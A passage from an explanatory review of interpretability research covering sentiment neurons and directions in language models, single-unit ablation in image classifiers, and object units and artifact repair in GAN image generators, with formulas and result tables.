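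The unclamped figures are high because the model had already read a review with the desired sentiment and tended to continue with that sentiment. A generator that ignored its starting text would be right about half the time if positive and negative originals were equally common. The experiment therefore measures how much the clamp adds when the prompt already has the desired sentiment, which is a harder test than steering without such a prompt. The results do not include separate rates for positive and negative reviews, so we cannot tell whether the clamp had more trouble producing negative ones, as the 2017 samples suggest.

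Clamping the neuron did not consistently make the writing less fluent. Eighty volunteers rated the reviews' fluency from 1 to 5. On Amazon the clamped model scored 3.47 and the unclamped one 3.21, while on Yelp the scores were 2.88 and 3.04. Some of the text was odd, though. One clamped review repeated almost word for word that the writer would never return to the store, then called it "still okay".

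### Sentiment directions in Transformers

In Transformers, researchers have mostly looked for sentiment in a direction across many neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly available models. They first filled templates such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with words of praise or dislike and recorded the hidden state at the adjective.

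The simplest way to obtain a direction from these recordings is to subtract the average state for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Tigges and colleagues tried this and four other methods. The resulting directions were similar in the first layer of GPT-2, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. None was sparse, meaning that the weight was spread over many neurons. They therefore found no counterpart to the sentiment neuron in the hidden state of these models.

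To find out whether the models use the direction, they swapped values between texts. Let h be the hidden state for one text, h* the state for a text of opposite sentiment, and d a direction of length 1. The altered state is

h − (h·d)d + (h*·d)d

This replaces the component of h along d with the corresponding component of h*. Unlike a clamp at ±1, the swap inserts an amount of sentiment that the model itself produced.

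Tigges and colleagues applied the swap in one layer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. They used SST phrases that the model had classified correctly, and counted how often its answer changed between positive and negative. A direction found by distributed alignment search changed 53.5 percent of the answers, compared with 17.4 percent for the difference of averages, 16.8 percent for a probe's direction and 0.6 percent for a random direction.

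Distributed alignment search does best because it adjusts the direction until swapping along it changes the model's answers as much as possible, whereas the other methods look only for a direction that separates positive from negative activations. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about emotions, that pushing activations along an accurate probe's direction may not change the text. Tigges and colleagues warn that a search that optimizes for effect can also find a direction that works by putting the model into unnatural states. They did at least fit their direction to the templates rather than to the SST phrases on which they tested it.

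They also ran the removal experiment that is missing for the sentiment neuron. In a larger Pythia model, they deleted the component along the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. On SST examples that the model had originally answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy to 82 percent. Commas express no sentiment themselves, so the model must store a summary of the preceding phrase there and use it later.

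The sentiment direction accounts for only part of how GPT-2 completes the template reviews. The researchers identified a group of components that complete these reviews and swapped their values at the adjective and the verb. Swapping along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3 percent of the predictions, while swapping along all directions reversed 97 percent.

To steer GPT-2, the team added multiples of the direction to its first layer while the model continued a favourable film review. The text became more negative as the multiple decreased, and was extremely hostile by −17. The evidence is again only samples, but they show a gradual transition between the extremes, which the 2017 table does not.

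Tigges and colleagues examined the neurons in GPT-2's intermediate layers whose outputs align most strongly with the sentiment direction. One responded to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", which in a review is usually praise. Another responded to "but" after "not bad". Such neurons seem to contribute to the sentiment signal in particular circumstances, and their contributions add up along the sentiment direction. The evidence for this is limited to a few examples.

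More recent work has tested steering on more models and against stricter controls. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) derived a direction from good news and added it to 50 emotionally neutral prompts in three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Adding the direction shifted 92 to 100 percent of the prompts towards positive sentiment, while subtracting it shifted only 70 to 84 percent towards negative sentiment. These figures count shifts of any size, and the average positive shift in the largest model was about a quarter of that in the smallest.

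Any sufficiently large change to a hidden state will alter the output, so experiments have to control for the size of the change. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) scales its positive and negative changes to equal length and compares them with changes of the same length in other directions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, show how much such controls can matter. Using two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion weights, they derived directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, from labelled texts. From these they computed an overall direction from negative to positive emotion.

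In the smaller model, the researchers added and subtracted this direction at 5 percent of the activation's length while the model classified film reviews. This moved the log-odds of answering "positive" by only 0.10, while the most effective of 50 random directions moved them by 0.22. The researchers then removed from the emotion directions a pattern that dominates the model's activations on neutral text, and the effect rose to 0.80. A direction computed from the sentiment labels moved the log-odds by 1.19, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3.

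Khan and colleagues also deleted the whole space spanned by the eight directions. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by more than nine points in both models, while deleting a random space with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one. But the emotion space accounts for much more of the activation, so deleting it also disturbs the model much more. They therefore removed only enough of it to match the random deletion in size. The extra loss shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On film reviews from SST, it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

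## Removing single units from image classifiers

Like the sentiment neuron, which responded very differently to praise and complaints, some units in image classifiers are selective. The 2014 scene classifier, for example, had units that detected buildings and lamps. Two groups ablated such units, meaning they switched them off, and disagreed about how much they matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that ablating a selective unit did no more harm than ablating an unselective one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the harm can be severe but falls on a few classes, so it is hard to see in average accuracy.

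### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An 11-layer convolutional network sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer one sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000. The researchers ablated units (whole channels in the convolutional networks) by clamping them to zero, which harmed the CIFAR-10 network less than clamping them to their average.

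They measured how selective a unit is with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. All the hidden layers used ReLU, so activations were never negative and the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

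The index gives low scores to units that respond to several classes, even if they are informative. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five. Then μ_rest is 4/9, and the unit scores only 0.38. But its activation always shows which half of the classes an image belongs to, which provides one bit of information. The unit that responds only to dogs provides about 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually inactive, and that rules out only one class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures this information in bits, and got similar results.

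Their first experiments measured how much a network depends on single units, selective or not. They ablated more and more units in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. The curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at chance, and an early fall means the network depends heavily on individual units.

Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained after some or all of the labels had been shuffled among the images. A shuffled label has nothing to do with what its image shows, so the network can only memorize it. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers had expected this because memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to remove a unit the network is using.

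They found a similar pattern without any shuffling. They trained 200 networks of the same design on ordinary CIFAR-10 data, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In a further 192 networks with different training settings, the area under the ablation curve closely tracked accuracy on new images, with a Spearman correlation of 0.914. (Spearman's correlation compares the order of two lists and runs from −1 to 1.)

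The researchers then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in the loss on test images. The correlation would be strongly positive if the networks relied mainly on selective units, but it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than the rest.

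Morcos and colleagues concluded that efforts to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading, and suggested that such units may even harm performance. The ablation results do not support the suggestion of harm. Removing a harmful unit would lower the loss, but the negative correlation shows only that removing selective units raised it less. Their other evidence came from batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training using their average and spread over a batch of examples. It made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. But it changes much else about training, so the lower selectivity may not have caused the robustness.

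### A bed detector and 365 scene classes

Bolei Zhou was first author of both the reply and the 2014 study of scene classifiers. For the reply, Zhou and colleagues removed units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, and recorded overall accuracy and the accuracy for each class.

In a version of AlexNet trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

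These figures are compatible because the test set had 200 images of each class, which makes overall accuracy the simple average of 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Even if the network had recognized every youth hostel before the ablation and none afterwards, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.27 points.

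Gains in other classes, which could also hide the damage, did not do so here, because the losses on youth hostels and bedrooms account for only about half of the overall drop. Zhou and colleagues describe the gains they saw as slight and found no sensible connection between the ablated unit and the classes that gained.

Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also affected fountains and hot springs. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background impaired the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. For more than half the units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while overall accuracy never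 fell by as much as one point. Looking only at the worst of 365 classes makes any ablation seem somewhat damaging, but erasing random directions in the same layer produced smaller worst-class losses.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced the classifier's remaining accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. The true drops may be a little smaller, since the researchers appear to have used the same images to choose the units and to measure accuracy.

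The researchers confirmed that ablating more selective units did less harm to overall accuracy, but they also found that it did more harm to the class each unit affected most. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's ablation, based on the unit's selectivity for each class. They fitted it to units from three copies of AlexNet with different starting weights and tested it on units from two more. It was right for 38 percent of the test units, far more often than random guessing among 365 classes would be.

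Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues agreed that removing one unit rarely changes overall accuracy much, and that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the size of the change. They disagreed about the value of studying selective units. Morcos and colleagues held that the units that are easiest to interpret are not the ones that explain good performance, while Zhou and colleagues held that such units show how the network recognizes particular classes.

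CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points. Damage to single classes should therefore be visible in the average, which makes the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 harder to explain. Neither group could show whether a network needs selective units, because both removed units only from networks that had learned to use them.

### Differences between layers and backup units

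Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, proposed that the negative correlation comes from comparing neurons in different layers. They used networks without convolutional layers for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, and averaged their results over 35 or 50 training runs. They scored each neuron in several ways, including mutual information and a second measure of selectivity:

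KL selectivity = max over classes y of D( P(T | y) ‖ P(T) )

Here T records whether the neuron is active, P(T) is how often it is active overall, and P(T | y) is how often it is active on class y. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that responds only to dogs scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while a neuron that responds to half the classes scores 1 bit. Mutual information ranks these two neurons in the opposite order.

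Amjad and colleagues then removed neurons in order of their scores. When they ranked all the neurons in the digit network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random. When they ranked the neurons within each layer separately, removing the most informative ones generally did the most harm.

Higher-scoring neurons can matter more within each layer but less across the whole network. Suppose removing two first-layer neurons with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 lowers accuracy by 8 and 10 points, respectively, while removing two second-layer neurons with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 lowers it by 1 and 3 points. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises here because first-layer neurons detect general features needed to recognize every class, while second-layer neurons are individually more informative but often duplicate one another.

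Amjad and colleagues believe this resolves the apparent conflict with the earlier result. But Morcos and colleagues had also compared units within single layers, and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was convolutional and used batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues tested no convolutional networks, and found only a weak relationship within layers in networks with batch normalization. Their explanation therefore fits their own networks better than those in the original study.

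The researchers removed neurons in groups because removing a single neuron often has a negligible effect when others can do the same job. In their CIFAR-10 network, about 100 of the 500 neurons in the fourth hidden layer were enough for full accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify. The layer evidently had much duplication. By contrast, only about 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 stopped the network from classifying, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect.

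Scores for single neurons can also miss neurons that are informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two neurons, each either on or off. An image belongs to one class if the neurons match and to another if they differ. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, so both can score zero, but together they determine it.

Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units from the small digit network described earlier, and found direct evidence of backup units. Removing a pair often did more harm than the two separate removals added together. The network still recognized more than half of the 6s when either unit 12 or unit 19 was removed alone, but misclassified those same 6s when both were removed. Removing a pair could also help more than the two separate removals added together. Removing unit 5 improved the recognition of 5s by 3.14 points and removing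 unit 10 improved it by 0.45, but removing both improved it by 5.16.

They also worked with VGG-19, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and removed up to a quarter of the channels in one layer at a time. Two of the later layers were much more sensitive than the rest, although the effect varied from class to class. They then removed a quarter of the channels in one of these two layers and retrained the network. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five most probable. After a single pass through the training data, accuracy was less than one point below the original. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80 percent of the layer was gone, and accuracy recovered to within four points of the original.

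### The units behind the ski resorts

Two years later, Bau, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran the most detailed test of class-specific damage in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. The network has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 units.

To label each unit, the researchers marked the places where its activation was in its top 1 percent. They compared these places with the regions that a separate vision system had identified as, for example, snow or an airplane. The score, called intersection over union, is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The researchers labeled each unit with the highest-scoring of 1,825 concepts and listed matches that scored at least 4 percent.

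That threshold is stricter than it may seem because a unit marks only 1 percent of all positions. If airplanes filled 5 percent of positions, a unit that marked only airplanes could score at most 20 percent. The best airplane unit scored 9 percent. The researchers also used its highest activation in each image to distinguish airplanes from other objects in ImageNet. Its accuracy was 85.6 percent, with airplanes and other objects weighted equally, although the network had never received a label for airplanes.

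They then clamped each unit to zero and measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Larger removals gave these results:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
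|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort figures are averages of the accuracy on ski resorts and the accuracy on other scenes, so they are not comparable with the class accuracies in the AlexNet experiment. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a figure of 81.4 percent means it recognizes about 63 percent of ski resorts, and 53.5 percent means it recognizes about 7 percent.

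Bau and colleagues repeated the test for every class. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 percent, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the choice of units cannot have inflated these results.

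Each class depends on a small part of the layer, but usually on more than one unit. Units also help to classify more than one class. Those among the four most important units for many classes matched human concepts best, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. Class selectivity is therefore an imperfect way to find units that detect objects, because a unit that detects snow well can help to identify several kinds of scene.

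The researchers also fooled the network by altering a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of units for beds, heads and sofas. In 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most tended to be the ones that ablation had shown to be important for the original class or the false one. This evidence is correlational. Clamping the units to their original values would test whether their changes cause the mistake.

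### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop such units in the first place. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), Morcos, by then at Facebook, and his co-author changed the training itself. They took the usual loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right class, and added a term for selectivity:

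loss = usual loss − α × (average selectivity)

The average covers every layer except the output. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network for each setting. Penalizing selectivity had little cost and in one network improved accuracy:

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
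|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57 to 53.60 percent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | about 1 point lower |

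Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward did so, and the largest lowered it to about 25 percent. This is much stronger evidence than the ablation results for the 2018 suggestion that selectivity can hurt performance, because the researchers changed selectivity directly.

The penalty might simply move selectivity from single units to directions that combine many units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The highest values they could find fell as the penalty grew, so training had not simply moved all of the selectivity into other directions. These values barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, so networks trained with the penalty could still have selective directions close to the output, even though their individual units were less selective. Later research often treats such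 directions as units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, counts any single number that a network computes from its input as a unit, including a neuron, a channel or the activation along a direction.

The less selective networks, like the retrained GloVe networks, show what the task requires rather than what an existing network relies on, so these results do not contradict the finding that AlexNet uses its bed detector.

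The penalty also acts only on class selectivity, and selectivity for simpler features may matter more. Amjad and colleagues cite a study by Ukita in which removing early-layer filters selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing unselective ones.

If networks don't need so much class selectivity, it is unclear why they develop it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in a 50-layer network over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the first three of the network's four blocks of layers, but stayed high in the last.

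The researchers then ablated channels at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, this did more harm early in training than later. But in each of the first three blocks, removing random channels did even more harm at every stage, so the most selective channels were not the most important even early in training. In the last block, removing the most selective channels did more harm at every stage than removing random ones.

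That difference between blocks helps explain the 2018 dispute. The bed and ski-resort experiments removed units from the last convolutional layer, while the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from early layers. It does not explain everything, since in later layers Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between selectivity and importance, while Ranadive and colleagues found a positive one.

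Ranadive and colleagues also penalized selectivity in the first three blocks, with α at −20. When they applied the penalty from the start, the network was significantly less accurate throughout training. When they waited even one epoch, it did about as well as a network without the penalty. When they applied it from the start but lifted it after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

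The researchers infer that selective units help the network learn at the very start of training and are left over afterward. One possible reason is that early and late layers compute very similar things at first, so the late layers can use class information from the early ones as a shortcut. They call this explanation speculation. The harm may have another cause, because a strong penalty on any property could disrupt the first epoch, when the weights are changing fastest. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the network much worse, which would fit this second explanation.

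## Switching objects on and off in image-generating networks

The ski-resort experiment removed units from a classifier to find out what it could no longer recognize. In an image generator, the units help produce the picture, so you can see the effect of changing them in the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) set small groups of units to zero, which removed trees from generated images of churches and people from generated images of conference rooms. They also made doors appear on buildings by holding other units at high values. David Bau was also first author of the ski-resort study, which followed in 2020 and repeats some of these experiments.

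The team worked mainly with Progressive GANs, which begin training on small images and gain layers as the images get larger. Each generator had learned from photographs of one kind of place, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms, and turned 512 random numbers into a 256 by 256 pixel image. Most interventions were in the fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit is an 8 by 8 grid, so one position in the grid corresponds roughly to a 32 by 32 pixel patch of the finished image.

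The later layers compute the whole image from the fourth layer's output, so that output must contain information about every visible tree. The researchers wanted to know how the layer represents this information. If a few units control the trees and the others hardly affect them, someone can change the trees without changing the buildings.

### Matching units with objects

In the first step, the researchers looked only for correlations. They generated images and ran them through a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. They then enlarged each unit's activation grid to the size of the image, marked where the values exceeded a threshold, and measured how much the marked area overlapped each object, using intersection over union as in the ski-resort study.

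They set the threshold separately for each pairing of a unit with an object, choosing the value that maximized

I / H

where I is the mutual information between the unit's marked area and the object's area, and H is their joint entropy, the total information in the two together. The ratio is 0 when one area gives no information about the other and 1 when each determines the other. The adjustable threshold avoids the low ceiling on scores that the fixed 1 percent threshold imposed in the ski-resort study. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 34 percent for tables, and one in a living-room generator scored 29 percent for sofas. The tables differed in color, material and viewpoint, so the unit did not simply correspond to a fixed pattern of pixels.

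Few objects had only one matching unit. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in the third layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator, 65 units in the fourth layer matched sofas. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers, 4 to 7. The first layer had almost none, and from layer 10 onward the units mostly matched materials, edges and colors. In the 2020 study's scene classifier, by contrast, most object detectors were in the last convolutional layers.

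Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human ones. For 201 of the 512 units in one layer, at least half the people who described a unit used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. One of the five disagreements shows that a unit's strongest responses can be misleading, because people called it a sofa unit after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, but across 1,000 images it mainly marked ceilings.

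### The average causal effect

A unit can be active where trees appear without helping to produce them, so the second step is to intervene. The researchers ablate a group of units by setting them to 0, and insert the group by setting each unit to a constant k, its average activation where the object is present. They can do either across the whole grid or only at chosen positions.

They then measure the average causal effect, or ACE, of the group on the object:

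ACE = (share of object pixels after insertion) − (share of object pixels after ablation)

Suppose that trees normally fill 10 percent of the pixels in some set of images, and that two groups of units have these invented effects:

| Group | No intervention | After ablation | After insertion | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 34% | 30 points |
| B | 10% | 9% | 39% | 30 points |

To compare rare objects with common ones, the researchers divide by the object's normal share, which gives 30/10 = 3 for both groups. But the generator relies on group A for most of its trees, while group B produces few of the usual trees but can add many new ones. The ACE combines whether the network uses a unit with whether someone can control the output through it, two effects that the toy network with h3 separated. The paper also reports the effects of removal and insertion separately.

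Finding the best group is a problem of its own, because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. The researchers therefore gave each unit u a strength α_u between 0 and 1 and made the intervention gradual. If r_u is the unit's normal activation, then its new value is

ablation: (1 − α_u)·r_u

insertion: α_u·k_u + (1 − α_u)·r_u

For a unit with an activation of 2 and a k of 6, a strength of 0.25 gives 1.5 in the ablation and 3 in the insertion. A strength of 1 gives 0 and 6, the full interventions. Small changes in α now produce small changes in the image, so an optimizer can improve all 512 strengths at once. It minimizes

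−ACE + λ·‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths and λ sets how much they cost. Each strength starts in proportion to the unit's intersection over union with the object, and the optimizer adjusts it over many random images and positions. Half of the positions contain the object. The other half do not, but would if every unit were set to its k. Without this selection, most trials for a rare object such as a door would fall on sky or grass and teach the optimizer nothing.

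This penalty lets many units keep a small strength, unlike the L1 penalty that exposed the sentiment neuron, so the researchers kept the 20 highest strengths and set the rest to zero. They used the same number for every object and generator to make the results comparable.

The ACE is also limited by the accuracy of the segmentation network that counts the pixels. Bau and colleagues put the network's average intersection over union for objects at 23.4 percent in the 2020 study. The network can also fail on unrealistic images. It detected sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older type of GAN. If an ablation deforms a table so much that the network no longer recognizes it, the table counts as removed.

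### What ablation removed

In generated conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, and ablating other groups of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Each group was the same for every image. Ablating the units for tables and chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it.

How easily an object could be removed depended on the scene as well as the object. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was about as hard as removing tables from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

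They did not test this idea, and the fixed limit of 20 units could also explain the results. If 20 units produce most of the curtains but 60 together produce the tables, ablating 20 will remove the curtains and only shrink the tables. Both explanations could be true, since a generator might use more units for objects that appear in nearly every training photograph. Ablating more table units could distinguish between them. If the tables eventually disappeared while the rest of the room stayed intact, the limit would be the cause.

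The 2020 study gives some evidence that several units can produce the same kind of object. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose peak activation predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator also generated many large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

In that study, Bau and colleagues also measured how well they could remove trees from images of churches. They skipped the optimization and took the 20 units with the highest intersection over union for trees. Ablating these units removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels, averaged over 10,000 images. The images still looked realistic, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood. They take this as strong evidence that the generator computes parts of the building that the trees then hide.

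The result does not quite establish that the unaltered network represents the wall hidden behind the trees. The later layers produce the altered image after the tree units are already at zero, and they might generate a plausible wall only then, based on the building on either side. Testing this would require looking for the wall's details in the unaltered network's activations and checking that they match the wall that appears after the ablation.

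### Doors on walls but not in trees

In the insertion experiments, the researchers clamped 20 door units to their k values at one position of the 8 by 8 grid in a church generator. This often produced a door when the position was on a building. The units received the same values each time, but the doors varied in size, angle, material and style, and matched the building around them. Positions with a window or bricks worked well. An existing door could become larger.

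The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on trees. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every grid position in 10,000 images. They used slightly different clamp values, setting each unit to the threshold of its top 1 percent of activations. Again, they could easily add doors to buildings, especially on top of windows, but almost never to trees or sky.

The effect of the door units depends on the activations around them, unlike that of h1 in the toy network, so the later layers are not simply copying a stored picture of a door into the image. The average effect of inserting a unit can hide large effects in some places and none in others, much as average accuracy hid the drop in accuracy on youth hostels.

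Bau and colleagues investigated the failed doors by inserting the door units at many positions and recording how much each later layer changed. They divided each channel's change by its usual magnitude so that channels with large activations would not dominate. The change grew from layer to layer until the twelfth. It was larger for insertions that visibly changed the image than for those that did not, and larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The researchers concluded that later layers can suppress a door that does not suit its surroundings, but they left open how this happens.

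A veto suggests that some part of the network detects a misplaced door and suppresses it. The measurements do not require this. Suppose a later unit computes

y = ReLU(door + wall − 1.5)

With door = 1 and wall = 1, y is 0.5, and the unit contributes to a door. If wall is 0 instead, the sum is −0.5 and ReLU returns 0. No door appears because the unit needs both signals, not because something suppressed the door. Demonstrating a veto would require finding units that respond to the tree or the sky, switching them off, and seeing whether the door appears.

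### Repairing faulty images

Some generated images contain defects, such as blotches and smeared textures. Bau and colleagues treated these artifacts as another kind of object. For each of the 512 units in the fourth layer, they looked at the ten images out of 1,000 that activated it most, and noted the units whose images had visible defects. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes, then ablated them all.

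The researchers measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of a standard image classifier's activations on real and generated images. A lower score is better, and identical sets of images score 0. The researchers also showed people the altered and original images and asked which looked more realistic, collecting 20,000 judgements.

| Units ablated | FID | Altered image preferred |
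|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units shows that the improvement came from these particular units, and that switching off 20 of 512 units does no measurable harm by itself. But the 10,000 generated images used for the FID were chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units, so they were worse than average. An ordinary sample contains many images with little to repair, so its score should improve less. The paper says that the repair beats the best GANs of the time, but its results compare the repaired generator only with the original, on these selected images.

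The exact figures are also uncertain, because a short summary of the same work gives different ones without explaining why. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports a fall in FID from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and a preference of 79.0 percent. The relative reductions in FID are close, at 37 and 39 percent.

The researchers also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of those images. Ten of the 20 worst-scoring units were among the 20 that people had picked.

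Two later studies from a Korean group ran harder tests of the repair. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) first hand-labeled images from three Progressive GANs and found artifacts in 17 percent of the churches, 39 percent of the faces and 41 percent of the bedrooms. They also found mistakes in the automatic ranking. For example, the unit with the fifth-worst FID in one layer of the church generator produced images that looked natural.

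Tousi and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognize defective images and used it to locate the defects. They scored units by how well their active areas overlapped with the defects. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units removed some defects that remained after ablation based on the FID ranking, such as a shadow across a church. But ablation based on either ranking failed to fix a hole in a wall or a faulty texture. Each kind of defect had several units of its own, and the 20 did not include all of those responsible for the texture. The texture improved when the researchers ablated 15 texture units they had picked by hand.

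Simply ablating more units is not a solution. In one church image, a stain in the corner shrank as the number of ablated units grew, but the trees and the building deteriorated at the same time. The units evidently contributed to normal parts of the image as well. Tousi and colleagues therefore reduced the activations without setting them all to zero, and spread the correction over the first six layers. A suspect unit's new value was

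0.9·(1 − d)·h

where h is its activation and d is its defect score, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45 percent of its activation, and one with a score of 1 keeps nothing. Applied to a fifth of the units in each layer, this gave a better FID than either kind of single-layer ablation on churches, faces and bedrooms.

In a follow-up, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, looked for artifact units without any labels. They had noticed that neurons in defective areas often respond only within a small region of the generator's random inputs: a slight change to the starting numbers, and the activation falls away. They scored images by how many such neurons were active, took the 1,000 worst out of 10,000, and weakened 100 suspect units. The results include StyleGAN2, a newer type of generator. The score here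 is a realism score, which compares an image with its nearest neighbors among real photographs, and higher is better:

| Generator and images | Random sample | Worst images | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 1.036 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 1.076 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
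| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
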